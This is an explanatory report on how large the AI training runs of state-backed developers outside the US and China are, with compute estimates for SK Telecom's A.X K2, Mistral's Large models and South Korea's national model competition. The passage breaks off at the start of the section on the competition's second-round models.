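# Sovereign and national-champion AI model training outside the United States and China

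## What is a national training run, and how is its size measured?

A national training run is the computation by which a state, or an organisation that a state owns, funds or favours, produces its own large AI model. The model is usually a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from trillions of words of examples and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the leading models. The two countries also hold ninety percent of the computing power needed for the most advanced AI, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Governments elsewhere have responded with programmes called "sovereign AI". Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, did much to popularise the phrase after he began using it on an earnings call in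 November 2023. Dale (2025) notes in *Sovereign AI in 2025* that Huang stood to gain, since states were the next rich customers for his chips.

A model consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start at random values. Training feeds the model text as tokens, each a word or piece of a word, and adjusts the parameters after every batch so that the model predicts text slightly better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The notation 1e25 FLOP means a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

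### Why states want their own models

Australia's national science agency argued that a country might need its own models if foreign ones became "too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed" (cited in Chavez, 2024, *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*). The Japanese project that trained Fugaku-LLM also named independence from foreign technology as a goal.

Governments most often give language as their reason for a national training run. Models that learn mainly from English text may serve other languages badly, and they reflect the assumptions of the places that text came from. Chavez describes a trial model for traditional Chinese that Taiwan's national academy released in 2023. When users asked it for the date of National Day, it gave China's, 1 October. Training text from China probably contributed to the error.

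The public record is thinner on security. CNAS lists protecting sensitive data and having access to advanced systems for defence and intelligence among the drivers. Chavez found that very few governments mention such aims in public, though he thought they were likely to be there in the background. Most governments also hope for jobs, investment and a domestic industry. Developers tend to cite several motives at once. For example, SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, trained a model within a government programme, and its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions both understanding Korean language and culture and relying less on foreign proprietary systems.

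Not all of these aims require training a model from scratch. A government that wants a model with better Korean or Thai can take a good foreign model and train it further in that language. This helps less if the government fears losing access to foreign models, because it can keep the ones it has already downloaded but has no guarantee of getting the next one. Only the ability to train from scratch protects it against that risk.

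### What counts as a national run

The term "sovereign AI" covers four different kinds of project. In the first, a state laboratory trains the model, as the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi does with its Falcon family. In the second, a private company, usually called a national champion, trains it with government support. The best-known example is Mistral in France, whose 2023 fundraising the French government backed. In the third, universities and public institutes train the model on a public supercomputer, as with Fugaku-LLM. In the fourth, a public body takes a foreign model with open weights, meaning that its developer has published the parameters for anyone to download, and continues training it on local text. Taiwan's TAIDE, for example, is built on the Llama models of the American company Meta.

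Continued pretraining, which adapts an existing model, is common because it costs a small fraction of a run from scratch. CNAS could identify the underlying model for 25 of the roughly 63 government-backed model projects in the index, and 14 of those 25 used Llama. Runs from scratch are also becoming more common. CNAS counted 21 such projects in June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024, though all were below the scale of the leading companies' runs.

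A training run counts in full as a national run only if it starts from scratch, and an adapted model counts only for the training that its adapters added. Singapore's SEA-LION models show why. Singapore trained the first version from scratch. Its largest model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 980 billion tokens, which comes to about 4e22 FLOP by the formula explained below. The second version started from Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, whose training took about 7.2e23 FLOP according to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Counting the second version in full would suggest that Singapore's training compute had grown more than seventeenfold, even though Meta did most of that training.

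Regulators have reason to count compute differently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the EU's AI Act for developers. When a developer builds on existing parameters, the Commission includes the compute used to produce them in the total, because the rule concerns what the finished model can do, regardless of who gave it those capabilities. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies another's model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is indicative, but it gives some idea of how much further training separates an adaptation from a new model.

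Training a model "from scratch" means only that its parameters start from random values. A.X K2 was trained this way, but much of its English text came from a collection that Nvidia had published, and other developers' open models generated part of its synthetic training text. A run can be national in this sense and still rely a good deal on foreign models.

### Counting the operations

The more direct of the two main methods starts from the design of the model. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter on its path takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations for each parameter and each token:

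training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which most layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, but its router picks 8 of 256 experts at a time, and one further expert processes every token, so only 33 billion parameters, about 5 percent of the total, are active for a single token. The formula in the Commission's guidelines covers models that use all their parameters on every token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, extends the formula to mixtures of experts by counting only active parameters.

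SK Telecom says that A.X K2 was trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens. Pretraining, the main run, used 8.2 trillion of these, and the rest went to post-training, the later stage that turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant. Six times 33 billion times 8.5 trillion is 1.7e24 FLOP. This figure is calculated from SK Telecom's disclosures, since the company published no total. The largest known run, for the American model Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, or some 300 times as much.

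The formula is approximate because it leaves out the operations that compare each token with the others in the same passage, which grow with the length of the passage. Erben and colleagues measured this omission for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. The formula gave 3.8e25 FLOP and a detailed count gave 4.06e25, a difference of about 6 percent. A.X K2 processed 7.8 trillion of its training tokens in passages of 4,096 tokens, so the omission is probably small there as well.

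The number of parameters is the easier of the two inputs to trust, because SK Telecom has published the model and anyone can download it and count them. Nobody can recover the number of tokens from the finished parameters, so the formula has to use the figure the developer reports. The second method is useful here because it draws on different facts.

### Counting the chips

The alternative is to ask how much arithmetic the hardware could have done in the time available, and what share of it the run achieved:

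training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

SK Telecom used 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips for about 70 days. Its report gives these figures both as the plan engineers used to calculate how large a model they could train and as a description of the actual run. The company had collected about 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate text but had only enough computing time to train on half as many.

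NVIDIA gives a peak speed of 36 petaFLOP/s (3.6e16 operations per second) for a board of eight B200s at 16-bit precision, the usual number format for training. According to a footnote, this is the "sparse" speed, which a chip reaches only when half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a fixed pattern. The speed for ordinary calculations is half that, or 2.25e15 FLOP/s per chip, which matches the value in Lockwood's reference page on the B200. At that speed, 512 chips running without a pause for 70 days would have performed 7.0e24 operations. The 1.7e24 from the first method is 24 percent of this, or 23 percent without the post-training tokens, which should be left out because the 70 days refer to pretraining.

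SK Telecom, however, did most of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, MXFP8, and the B200 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. At that speed, the chips could have done 1.4e25 operations, so utilisation falls to about 12 percent. This is strictly the right figure, since Epoch AI agrees with Erben and colleagues that the peak speed should be the one for the format used in training. The 24 percent figure is still useful for comparison with 16-bit runs. The estimate of 1.7e24 FLOP is the same either way, because both Epoch AI and the Commission count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

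| Quantity for A.X K2 | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, pretraining only | 6 × 33e9 × 8.2e12 | 1.6e24 |
| Operations, all tokens | 6 × 33e9 × 8.5e12 | 1.7e24 |
| Chips' limit at 16-bit speed | 512 × 6.05e6 s × 2.25e15 | 7.0e24 |
| Chips' limit at 8-bit speed | 512 × 6.05e6 s × 4.5e15 | 1.4e25 |
| Wrong count, with inactive parameters | 6 × 688e9 × 8.5e12 | 3.5e25 |

The last row shows the effect of the most common mistake, putting all 688 billion parameters into the formula. The resulting estimate is two and a half times larger than the chips could have performed at their theoretical maximum speed.

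Utilisation was so low partly because some of the arithmetic stayed in slower, more precise formats, and because chips in any large run spend time waiting for data from one another. SK Telecom also saved memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputing them when needed. This recomputation adds roughly one more forward pass, which raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The chips therefore actually performed about 2.2e24 operations in pretraining, or 16 percent of the 8-bit peak. Recomputation teaches the model nothing new, and both the European Commission and the six-operation formula leave it out of training compute.

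The two methods are not independent measurements for A.X K2, because the utilisation was calculated from the first method's result. The chip count shows only that the run SK Telecom describes was possible on the hardware it names. If the company had disclosed only its chips and its 70 days, an outsider would have had to guess utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains the institute's methods, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical of large runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent. At 30 to 50 percent of the 8-bit peak, the estimate would have been 4.2e24 to 7.0e24 FLOP, between two and a half and just over four times too high. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when some inputs are guesses. That finding dates from 2022, before 8-bit training was common, and it looks optimistic for runs like this one.

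Epoch AI counts the computing operations used in a training run whenever the developer has disclosed enough information. Erben and colleagues prefer chip time for regulation, arguing that cloud providers can help confirm it and that it reveals fewer trade secrets. In practice, the measure used usually depends on what the developer chooses to announce. Where a developer has disclosed only a cost, Epoch AI has sometimes used chip rental prices to estimate the chip time.

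### Working back from test scores

Some developers disclose neither tokens nor chips, so Epoch AI has inferred their models' training compute from scores on benchmarks (standard tests). For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to estimate how much compute would ordinarily produce the model's score, and takes the median estimate across all available benchmarks.

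To measure the error, Epoch AI held back models of known size in turn and estimated each from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5.0. The method estimates how much compute an average developer of the period would have needed, so it overestimates the size of efficient runs. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model that used 1.0e24 FLOP, was estimated at 4.6e24 because its developers had got unusually good results from little computation. Meta's Llama 3 405B, which used 3.8e25 FLOP, was estimated at 2.6e25.

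Estimating training compute from benchmark scores also goes wrong when comparing models from different periods. SK Telecom trained A.X K1, the predecessor of A.X K2, on about 10 trillion tokens, using 2.0e24 FLOP. A.X K2 has the same 33 billion active parameters and used about 15 percent less compute. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, was nevertheless 27.8 percent, up from 8.3, and its score on a set of hard mathematics problems was 45.8, up from 1.0. Anyone using a curve fitted to older models would infer a large increase in compute. SK Telecom credits better data, and both models also reason at length before they answer, which raises scores without adding to training compute. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models for this reason. Researchers also cannot use such estimates to test whether more compute makes better models, because the method already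 assumes that it does.

Epoch AI labels the estimates in its database by how far off they might be. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value nine times out of ten, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Developers reporting to the Commission must be accurate to within 30 percent, since they have their own records. The estimate for A.X K2 belongs in the confident class because its parameter and token counts are both public. A twofold difference between two models means very little when outsiders have had to guess the size of both.

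### What the estimates leave out

A count of training tokens most easily misses post-training. This stage includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each and shifts towards the ones that scored well. Producing the answers takes computation that a figure for training text does not reflect. For A.X K2, this extra computation was small. SK Telecom used about 100,000 prompts with 16 answers to each, and even if every answer had been as long as the longest passage the model was trained to handle, generating and learning from them would have taken about 6e22 FLOP, around 3 percent of the total. For other models it can be much larger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the leading companies now use large amounts of computation on models after pretraining. An estimate from pretraining tokens alone will therefore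 tend to understate the leaders' runs by more than a run like SK Telecom's. Chip time covers post-training only if the stated period does, and SK Telecom's 70 days do not. Test scores reflect post-training, but they also reflect everything else that makes a model good.

None of the methods counts the work that comes before the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, say this work includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, and complete models that are never released. They found that final runs took only a small share of research and development compute spending at the three companies they examined, OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs may account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. SK Telecom's report mentions such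 preliminary work, including trials on a 20-billion-parameter model and reinforcement-learning runs that collapsed when two parts of the system used mismatched number formats, but it gives no total.

The Commission's definition also excludes failed experiments, on the reasoning that they improve a model only through what people learn from them. That rule is sensible for comparing finished models, but a finance ministry that budgets by it will miss part of the cost. A government that pays for 512 chips for 70 days has paid only for the last step, and someone must already have paid for the experiments that made that step likely to work.

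## How large are Mistral's training runs in France?

Three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Mistral AI*. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 1e25 FLOP to train. American and Chinese companies made 30 of them, Mistral made two, and Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, made one.

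Mistral's flagship training runs do not seem to have grown much since 2024. Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, probably took between 1e25 and 2e25 FLOP, about the same as the two flagships of 2024. All of these estimates rely on partial disclosures, and some have much stronger evidence behind them than others.

### The two flagships of 2024

Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large took 1.1e25 FLOP to train. Epoch calculated the number of chip-hours by dividing a known training cost by the hourly chip prices of Scaleway, a French cloud company. On Nvidia's H100 at 40 percent utilisation, 1.1e25 FLOP takes about 7.7 million chip-hours, or about 3,600 chips running for three months.

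This method may underestimate the chip-hours Mistral used, because large customers often pay less than the list price. If Mistral got a one-third discount, the same budget would have bought 50% more chip-hours. The method could also overestimate the size of the final run, because a company's figure for "training" may include experiments and failed attempts.

Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large 2 took 2.1e25 FLOP, based on what it knew about Mistral Large, details of the training cluster and an estimate from benchmark scores. Any mistake about Mistral Large may therefore have carried over to Large 2, and the benchmark method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI marks its estimates for both models as "low-precision", the middle of its three grades. They are good evidence that Mistral was training models with around 1e25 FLOP in 2024, but only weak evidence that Large 2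 took more computation than Large.

### Mistral Large 3

Mistral spent much of 2025 on smaller models and reinforcement learning. In June it released Magistral, its first family of reasoning models. Contrary Research's *Mistral AI* describes the larger of the two, Magistral Medium, as the existing Mistral Medium 3 with reinforcement learning added. The next flagship, Mistral Large 3, followed on 2 December 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, according to Mistral (2025). NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* says that Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,000 H200 chips.

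Those facts are not enough for an estimate by either of the main methods. Mistral keeps the number of training tokens secret. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on openness, likewise found no information about Large 3's pretraining data. Mistral also does not appear to have published how long the run lasted.

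Large 3's training compute can still be estimated for different run lengths. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, about 9.9e14 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At 40 percent utilisation, 3,000 H200s perform about 1.0e23 operations a day. A 60-day run would have used 6.2e24 FLOP, or 3.7e24 at the 24 percent utilisation that SK Telecom achieved by the same 16-bit measure. At 40 percent, reaching 1e25 FLOP would have taken more than three months, and matching the estimate for Large 2 would have taken almost seven. Large 3 therefore probably used less training compute than Large 2, unless Mistral devoted the whole cluster to it for an unusually long time.

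A filing for a different model gives a rough lower limit on the compute used to train Large 3. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Mistral's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Ministral 3 8B, a small model that went on sale the same day as Large 3. The form offers three size bands for text, and Mistral ticked the highest, "more than 10 trillion" tokens. If Large 3 was trained on at least as much text, which is likely but unconfirmed, it took at least 2.5e24 FLOP.

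### Mistral Large 4: what Mistral has disclosed

Mistral announced Large 4 on 6 October 2026. Like Large 3, it is a mixture of experts. According to the company's documentation, it has 1.05 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active, plus a 1.6-billion-parameter component for reading images. It has 56 percent more total parameters than Large 3, but only a fifth more active ones.

Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, in what it calls its own data centres in Europe. GPUs are the chips that do the arithmetic in AI training, and Grace Blackwell systems combine Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs with its Grace processors. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’* (Franzen, 2026) gives a rounder figure of 4,000 GPUs and reports that training took roughly two months. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same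 two figures and adds that training used about 10 megawatts of power.

The duration is the least certain of these numbers. It comes from press coverage, and *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026) says that the company did not specify how long the run took. Mistral may have given the figure to some reporters in briefing material. "Roughly two months" could mean anything from about 45 to 75 days, and it may or may not include the reinforcement learning that Mistral had begun before the launch.

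### Estimating Large 4 from its chips

A Blackwell GPU in one of these systems has a peak speed of about 2.5e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, slightly more than the B200 chips that SK Telecom used. Over 60 days, 3,800 of them could perform at most 4.9e25 FLOP. The total would be 1.2e25 FLOP at 24 percent utilisation and 2.0e25 at 40 percent, the middle of the range that Epoch AI considers typical. The table shows how the result changes with the less certain inputs. Its last column gives the number of tokens on which a model with 49 billion active parameters could be trained with that much computation.

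| Assumption | FLOP at peak speed | FLOP at 24% | FLOP at 40% | Tokens implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 GPUs, 60 days | 4.9e25 | 1.2e25 | 2.0e25 | 40 to 67 trillion |
| 4,000 GPUs, 60 days | 5.2e25 | 1.2e25 | 2.1e25 | 42 to 71 trillion |
| 3,800 GPUs, 45 days | 3.7e25 | 8.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 30 to 50 trillion |
| 7,600 GPUs, 60 days | 9.8e25 | 2.4e25 | 3.9e25 | 80 to 134 trillion |

The last row reflects a disagreement about what counts as a chip. Nvidia sells a Grace Blackwell unit that joins two GPUs to one Grace processor, and Deutscher interprets Mistral's 3,800 chips as 3,800 of these units. That would mean 7,600 GPUs, which would double every estimate.

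The power figure makes a count of 7,600 GPUs unlikely. Ten megawatts shared among 3,800 GPUs is 2.6 kilowatts each, which has to cover the processors, networking and perhaps cooling. Shared among 7,600, it is only 1.3 kilowatts each, and a Blackwell GPU can draw more than 1 kilowatt by itself. For comparison, Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU*, reports that Mistral's site near Paris will have 44 megawatts of computing power once 13,800 Grace Blackwell chips are in place. That is 3.2 kilowatts per chip, though some of the power may go to other equipment. Mistral also wrote "GPUs" in its own announcement, so 3,800 is very probably the right number.

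### Do the implied tokens make sense?

Forty trillion tokens would be a lot of text. The same formula gives 15 to 16 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 3.8e25 FLOP, and SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on 8.5 trillion. Mistral may well have had more data than either company. It says a significant share of Large 4's data was multilingual, covering more than 160 languages, and the model also learned from images, which count as tokens too. Developers can get more training tokens by repeating good text or generating text with other models. These factors make 40 trillion plausible, but 67 trillion would be extraordinary.

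The token count therefore points to the lower end of the range, or perhaps below it. If Mistral trained on 30 trillion tokens, the run used 8.8e24 FLOP, and utilisation was 18 percent of the 16-bit peak. If it trained on 20 trillion, the run used 5.9e24 FLOP, and utilisation was 12 percent. Utilisation that low would be poor but not absurd, particularly if the two months included restarts or a period of reinforcement learning. However, Mistral has not said which number format it used, and an efficient 8-bit run could have exceeded 40 percent of the 16-bit peak.

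The best single estimate of Large 4's training compute is probably about 1.2e25 FLOP, though anything from 6e24 to 2.5e25 is possible. Mistral has published no token count for the model, and no training-data summary seems to be public. A summary on the standard EU form would only show whether the text exceeded 10 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's list predates Large 3 and Large 4, and Epoch does not seem to have published an estimate for Large 4 since. Mistral presumably has its own count, because the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. The estimate is too close to that threshold for an outsider to tell whether Large 4 exceeds it.

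The number of active parameters is a minor uncertainty by comparison. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, gives 52 billion for the version Mistral finally released, rather than the 49 billion in the documentation. Using the higher figure would lower the implied token count by 6 percent and would not change a chip-based estimate.

### Three more weeks of reinforcement learning

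Mistral opened Large 4 to the public before the model was finished. It continued reinforcement learning for another three weeks and released the improved model's weights at the end of October.

Unusually, there is enough information to estimate this part's compute from token counts. Deutscher reports that Large 4's rollouts, the model's attempts at tasks, produced 33 billion tokens a day and that Mistral used just under half of them to adjust the model. Producing a token takes one forward pass, or two operations per active parameter, so producing them all takes 3.2e21 FLOP a day. Training on a token takes six operations per active parameter, which adds 4.7e21 FLOP a day for about 16 billion tokens. The total is 7.9e21 FLOP a day, or about 1.7e23 FLOP over three weeks.

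The three weeks of reinforcement learning used an estimated 1.4 percent of the main run's 1.2e25 FLOP. The estimate leaves out the documents and program output that the model read during its tasks, as well as the extra computation needed for very long passages, so the true figure may be several times larger. Even five times as much would be about 7 percent of the main run. Mistral has not said how long the reinforcement learning had been running before the launch, but each earlier month at the same rate would have added only about 2.4e23 FLOP. The model improved a lot for this amount of computation, with its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, rising from 28 to 41 percent in those three weeks.

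If all 3,800 GPUs had worked on reinforcement learning for 21 days at 24 to 40 percent utilisation, they would have performed between 4.1e24 and 6.9e24 operations, at least 25 times the estimate from tokens. The gap is partly because Mistral was also serving the public preview from the same data centres. Generating text also uses chips inefficiently, because they produce each rollout one token at a time and spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. Chip time is therefore a poor guide to how much computation this stage used, although it is what Mistral has to pay for.

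### Have Mistral's runs grown?

| Flagship | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 2024 | 1.1e25 | Epoch AI, from training cost and rental prices |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2024 | 2.1e25 | Epoch AI, from cluster details and test scores |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 3.7e24 to 6.2e24 | Calculated from 3,000 H200s, assuming 60 days |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.2e25 to 2.0e25 | Calculated from 3,800 Blackwell GPUs and a reported two months |

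Taken at face value, these estimates show no growth in about two years. Large 4 used an estimated 0.6 to 0.95 times as much compute as Large 2, and 1.1 to 1.8 times as much as the original Large. The errors are big enough to hide some growth. If Epoch AI overestimated Large 2 by its method's average factor of 2.2, and Large 4 was at the top of its range, then compute roughly doubled. A tenfold increase is very hard to reconcile with the evidence, because 3,800 GPUs could not have performed 2e26 operations in two months even at their full theoretical speed.

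The comparison between Large 3 and Large 4 is firmer in one respect, because Mistral disclosed the hardware used for both. Large 4's cluster had 27 percent more chips than Large 3's, and its peak speed was 3.2 times as high, mostly because each chip was faster. If both runs lasted equally long and were equally efficient, Large 4 took about three times as much computation as Large 3. The computation Mistral used for training seems to have fallen below its 2024 level with Large 3 and then returned to it with Large 4.

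Some of this was probably deliberate. Mistral chose a design that keeps the operations per token low, and according to Franzen, it stresses how little hardware Large 4 required compared with the biggest American projects. The same amount of computation also produces a better model in 2026 than it did in 2024. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China in those tests, though it ranked behind several Chinese models. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Franzen that larger models would follow.

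### From rented chips to owned ones

In its estimate for the first Mistral Large, Epoch AI assumes that Mistral rented chips by the hour. It is unclear who owned the 3,000 H200s used to train Large 3. Mistral says it trained Large 4 in its own data centres, and much is known about how it got them.

In February 2025 Mistral and Eclairion, a French firm that designs data centres for densely packed equipment, announced a site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. Laurent reports that Mistral completed a loan of $830 million (€722 million) on 30 March 2026 to equip the site with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 Grace Blackwell chips. The lenders were BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, HSBC, La Banque Postale, Natixis, the Japanese bank MUFG and Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank. The loan works out at about $60,000 per chip, presumably including the surrounding servers. Because Eclairion built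 the site, "own data centres" may mean that Mistral owns the machines rather than the buildings.

Mistral has not said whether Large 4's 3,800 GPUs came from this order or were installed at this site. The announcement mentions only Europe, and the company is also expanding outside France. IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3* lists a €1.2 billion deal for facilities in Sweden. France is the most likely location, given what is known to have been financed by spring 2026.

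Either way, the order of 13,800 chips was 3.6 times as large as the cluster that trained Large 4. A 60-day training run on all of them would use between 4.3e25 and 7.2e25 FLOP at the same utilisation as before. That would be the first clear increase over 2024, and Mistral could do it without buying anything more, although it also needs chips to run its models for customers and to rent out. The company plans to have 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030.

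Mistral's capital has grown much faster than its training runs. It raised €105 million in its first funding round, in June 2023. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for printing advanced chips, later led its third large round, the Series C. In September 2026, Mistral raised €3 billion in a Series D that valued it at more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round that any European technology company has completed. Samsung Electronics of South Korea led the round. The co-leaders were the investment firm PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund, which the investment firm EQT manages. The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg joined as a new investor, and Bpifrance, an existing shareholder, invested again.

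### In what sense is Mistral a national champion?

The French state backed Mistral's fundraising early on and is now a shareholder and lender through Bpifrance. Mistral presents its work as a public cause. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has written that a technological gap leaves Europeans "increasingly reliant on foreign dominance". Before releasing Large 4's weights, Mistral gave state authorities and selected partners a version with fewer restrictions and stronger cybersecurity abilities.

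Mistral's status as a national champion, however, comes from the French government's favour, not from state ownership or command. Nothing public suggests that the government ordered Large 4, paid for the run directly or supplied the machines for it. Bpifrance is one of 23 investors that Mistral names in the Series D, but the company did not publish how much each invested, so the public share of the €3 billion is unknown. Many of the others are American, including the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst. Nvidia, which supplies Mistral's chips, is also an investor.

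"National" is also a slightly narrow description of Mistral, whose public money comes from Luxembourg and the EU as well as from France. Mistral usually calls itself European, and it trained Large 4 on every official language of the EU. It can offer a government evidence that a European company can train a model of about 1e25 FLOP from scratch on machines it controls. It can also offer weights that anyone who has downloaded them can keep using whatever happens to the company. Its next model still depends on Nvidia continuing to sell it chips and on the US government continuing to allow those sales.

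## What has South Korea's state-run model competition trained?

South Korea's government pays several companies at once to train large models and drops the weakest about every six months, instead of picking one national champion at the start. The first two rounds ran from August 2025 to August 2026. Three of the four models in the second round took between about 1.0e24 and 1.7e24 FLOP to train, a seventh or less of the estimate for Mistral Large 4. The fourth, LG AI Research's K-EXAONE 2.0, has the most parameters, but LG made it by enlarging an earlier model, so its training compute is harder to estimate.

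SK Telecom and Upstage, which published token counts in both rounds, each used less training computation in the second round than in the first.

### How the competition works

The Ministry of Science and ICT announced the competition in June 2025. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes it as a tournament. Fifteen consortia applied, ten passed a document review, and the ministry chose five in August 2025. The leaders of those five were Naver Cloud, part of the search company Naver; LG AI Research, the LG conglomerate's AI laboratory; SK Telecom; NC AI, which belongs to a video game company; and the startup Upstage.

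The ministry planned to cut the field from five teams to four, then three, then two, with an evaluation about every six months. Each losing team's resources would pass to the remaining teams. The ministry would name two winners at the end of 2026 and help them train larger models during 2027. In both rounds so far, benchmarks have counted for 40 points out of 100, expert assessments for 35 and tests by users for 25.

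### What the state supplies

According to Kan and colleagues, the government rented chips with the combined speed of about 3,000 Nvidia H100s from SK Telecom and Naver for the first round. It divided them among the other three teams, so SK Telecom and Naver presumably trained on their own chips. The government also spent about $45 million on data, mostly paying Korean companies for books, news articles and broadcasts. All five teams could use this material, along with some government records. Each team got about $2 million to buy more data and could claim about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, though only Upstage did.

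Kan and colleagues put the total budget at about $350 million. They list less than $60 million in first-round spending on data and recruitment, so chips probably account for most of the rest.

The ministry described its support in chips when it announced the second-round result in August 2026, so the dollar figures come from Kan and colleagues. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry provided around 768 Nvidia B200s in the first half of 2026 and planned about 1,000 for the second half. It is unclear from the article whether each team gets that many or the teams share them.

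The figure of 768 B200s is almost certainly for each team. SK Telecom alone used 512, and Kan and colleagues give a figure of 768 for Motif Technologies, a startup that joined the competition in 2026. Upstage reports using 2 million B200 chip-hours for its second-round model. That would take 108 days on 768 chips, but 434 days on a quarter of them, which is longer than the competition had been running.

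A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision. If the three teams that received chips in the first round got equal shares, each had about 1,000 H100-equivalents. That rose to about 1,750 per team in the first half of 2026 and 2,270 in the second. The latest increase comes entirely from having fewer teams, since the total number of chips fell slightly, from 3,072 (four teams with 768 each) to 3,000 (three teams with 1,000 each).

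### The first-round models

SK Telecom sized the training run for its first entry, A.X K1, to fit the competition's timetable. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the company had about four months for the whole project and allowed 75 days for training on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips. It assumed that each chip would sustain 3.84e14 FLOP/s, or 39 percent of the 16-bit peak, which gave a compute budget of 2.5e24 FLOP. It then chose a model to fit that budget, with 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active.

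The actual run used less compute than planned, at 2.0e24 FLOP for the 10 trillion tokens that SK Telecom reports. The three training stages in its report add up to only 9.3 trillion tokens, which would lower the total to 1.8e24 FLOP. Compute fell short even though SK Telecom expanded the cluster to 1,536 chips partway through, so either the chips ran more slowly than it had assumed or the run finished in fewer than 75 days.

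Upstage entered Solar Open, which has 102 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. It trained the model on 20 trillion tokens, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). The training took 1.4e24 FLOP. LG AI Research entered K-EXAONE, which has 236 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active.

### Why the ministry disqualified Naver

In January 2026 NC AI finished last and dropped out, as the rules required. The ministry then disqualified Naver Cloud because its entry used vision and audio encoders from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. An encoder is a separate network that turns an image or a sound into numbers that a language model can process.

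Naver argued that it had already developed its own encoders and could switch to them at any time. Kan and colleagues add in its defence that the government had been unclear about what teams could take from open models. The government settled the question only after the teams had submitted their entries, deciding that they could copy a foreign design but had to train every component themselves, including auxiliary ones, from newly initialised parameters. The ministry refused to reinstate Naver.

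The principle behind the ministry's decision is sensible, because a team that uses another developer's trained parameters has not shown that it can produce them. Training a model from scratch differs from adapting an existing one in the same way. Naver still had a fair complaint about the timing, since it could presumably have replaced the encoders if it had known the rule.

The rule covers a model's parameters but not its training data, so teams could still train on text that foreign companies had assembled. SK Telecom used text from Nvidia, whose collections later supplied about 70 percent of the text for Motif's entry.

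To fill the empty place, the ministry held an additional selection and admitted Motif in February 2026. Motif had fewer than 30 staff, and its first pretrained model, released in June 2025, had only 2.6 billion parameters. Critics also objected to the additional selection because the ministry had changed its original rules to let a new team in (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

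### The second-round models
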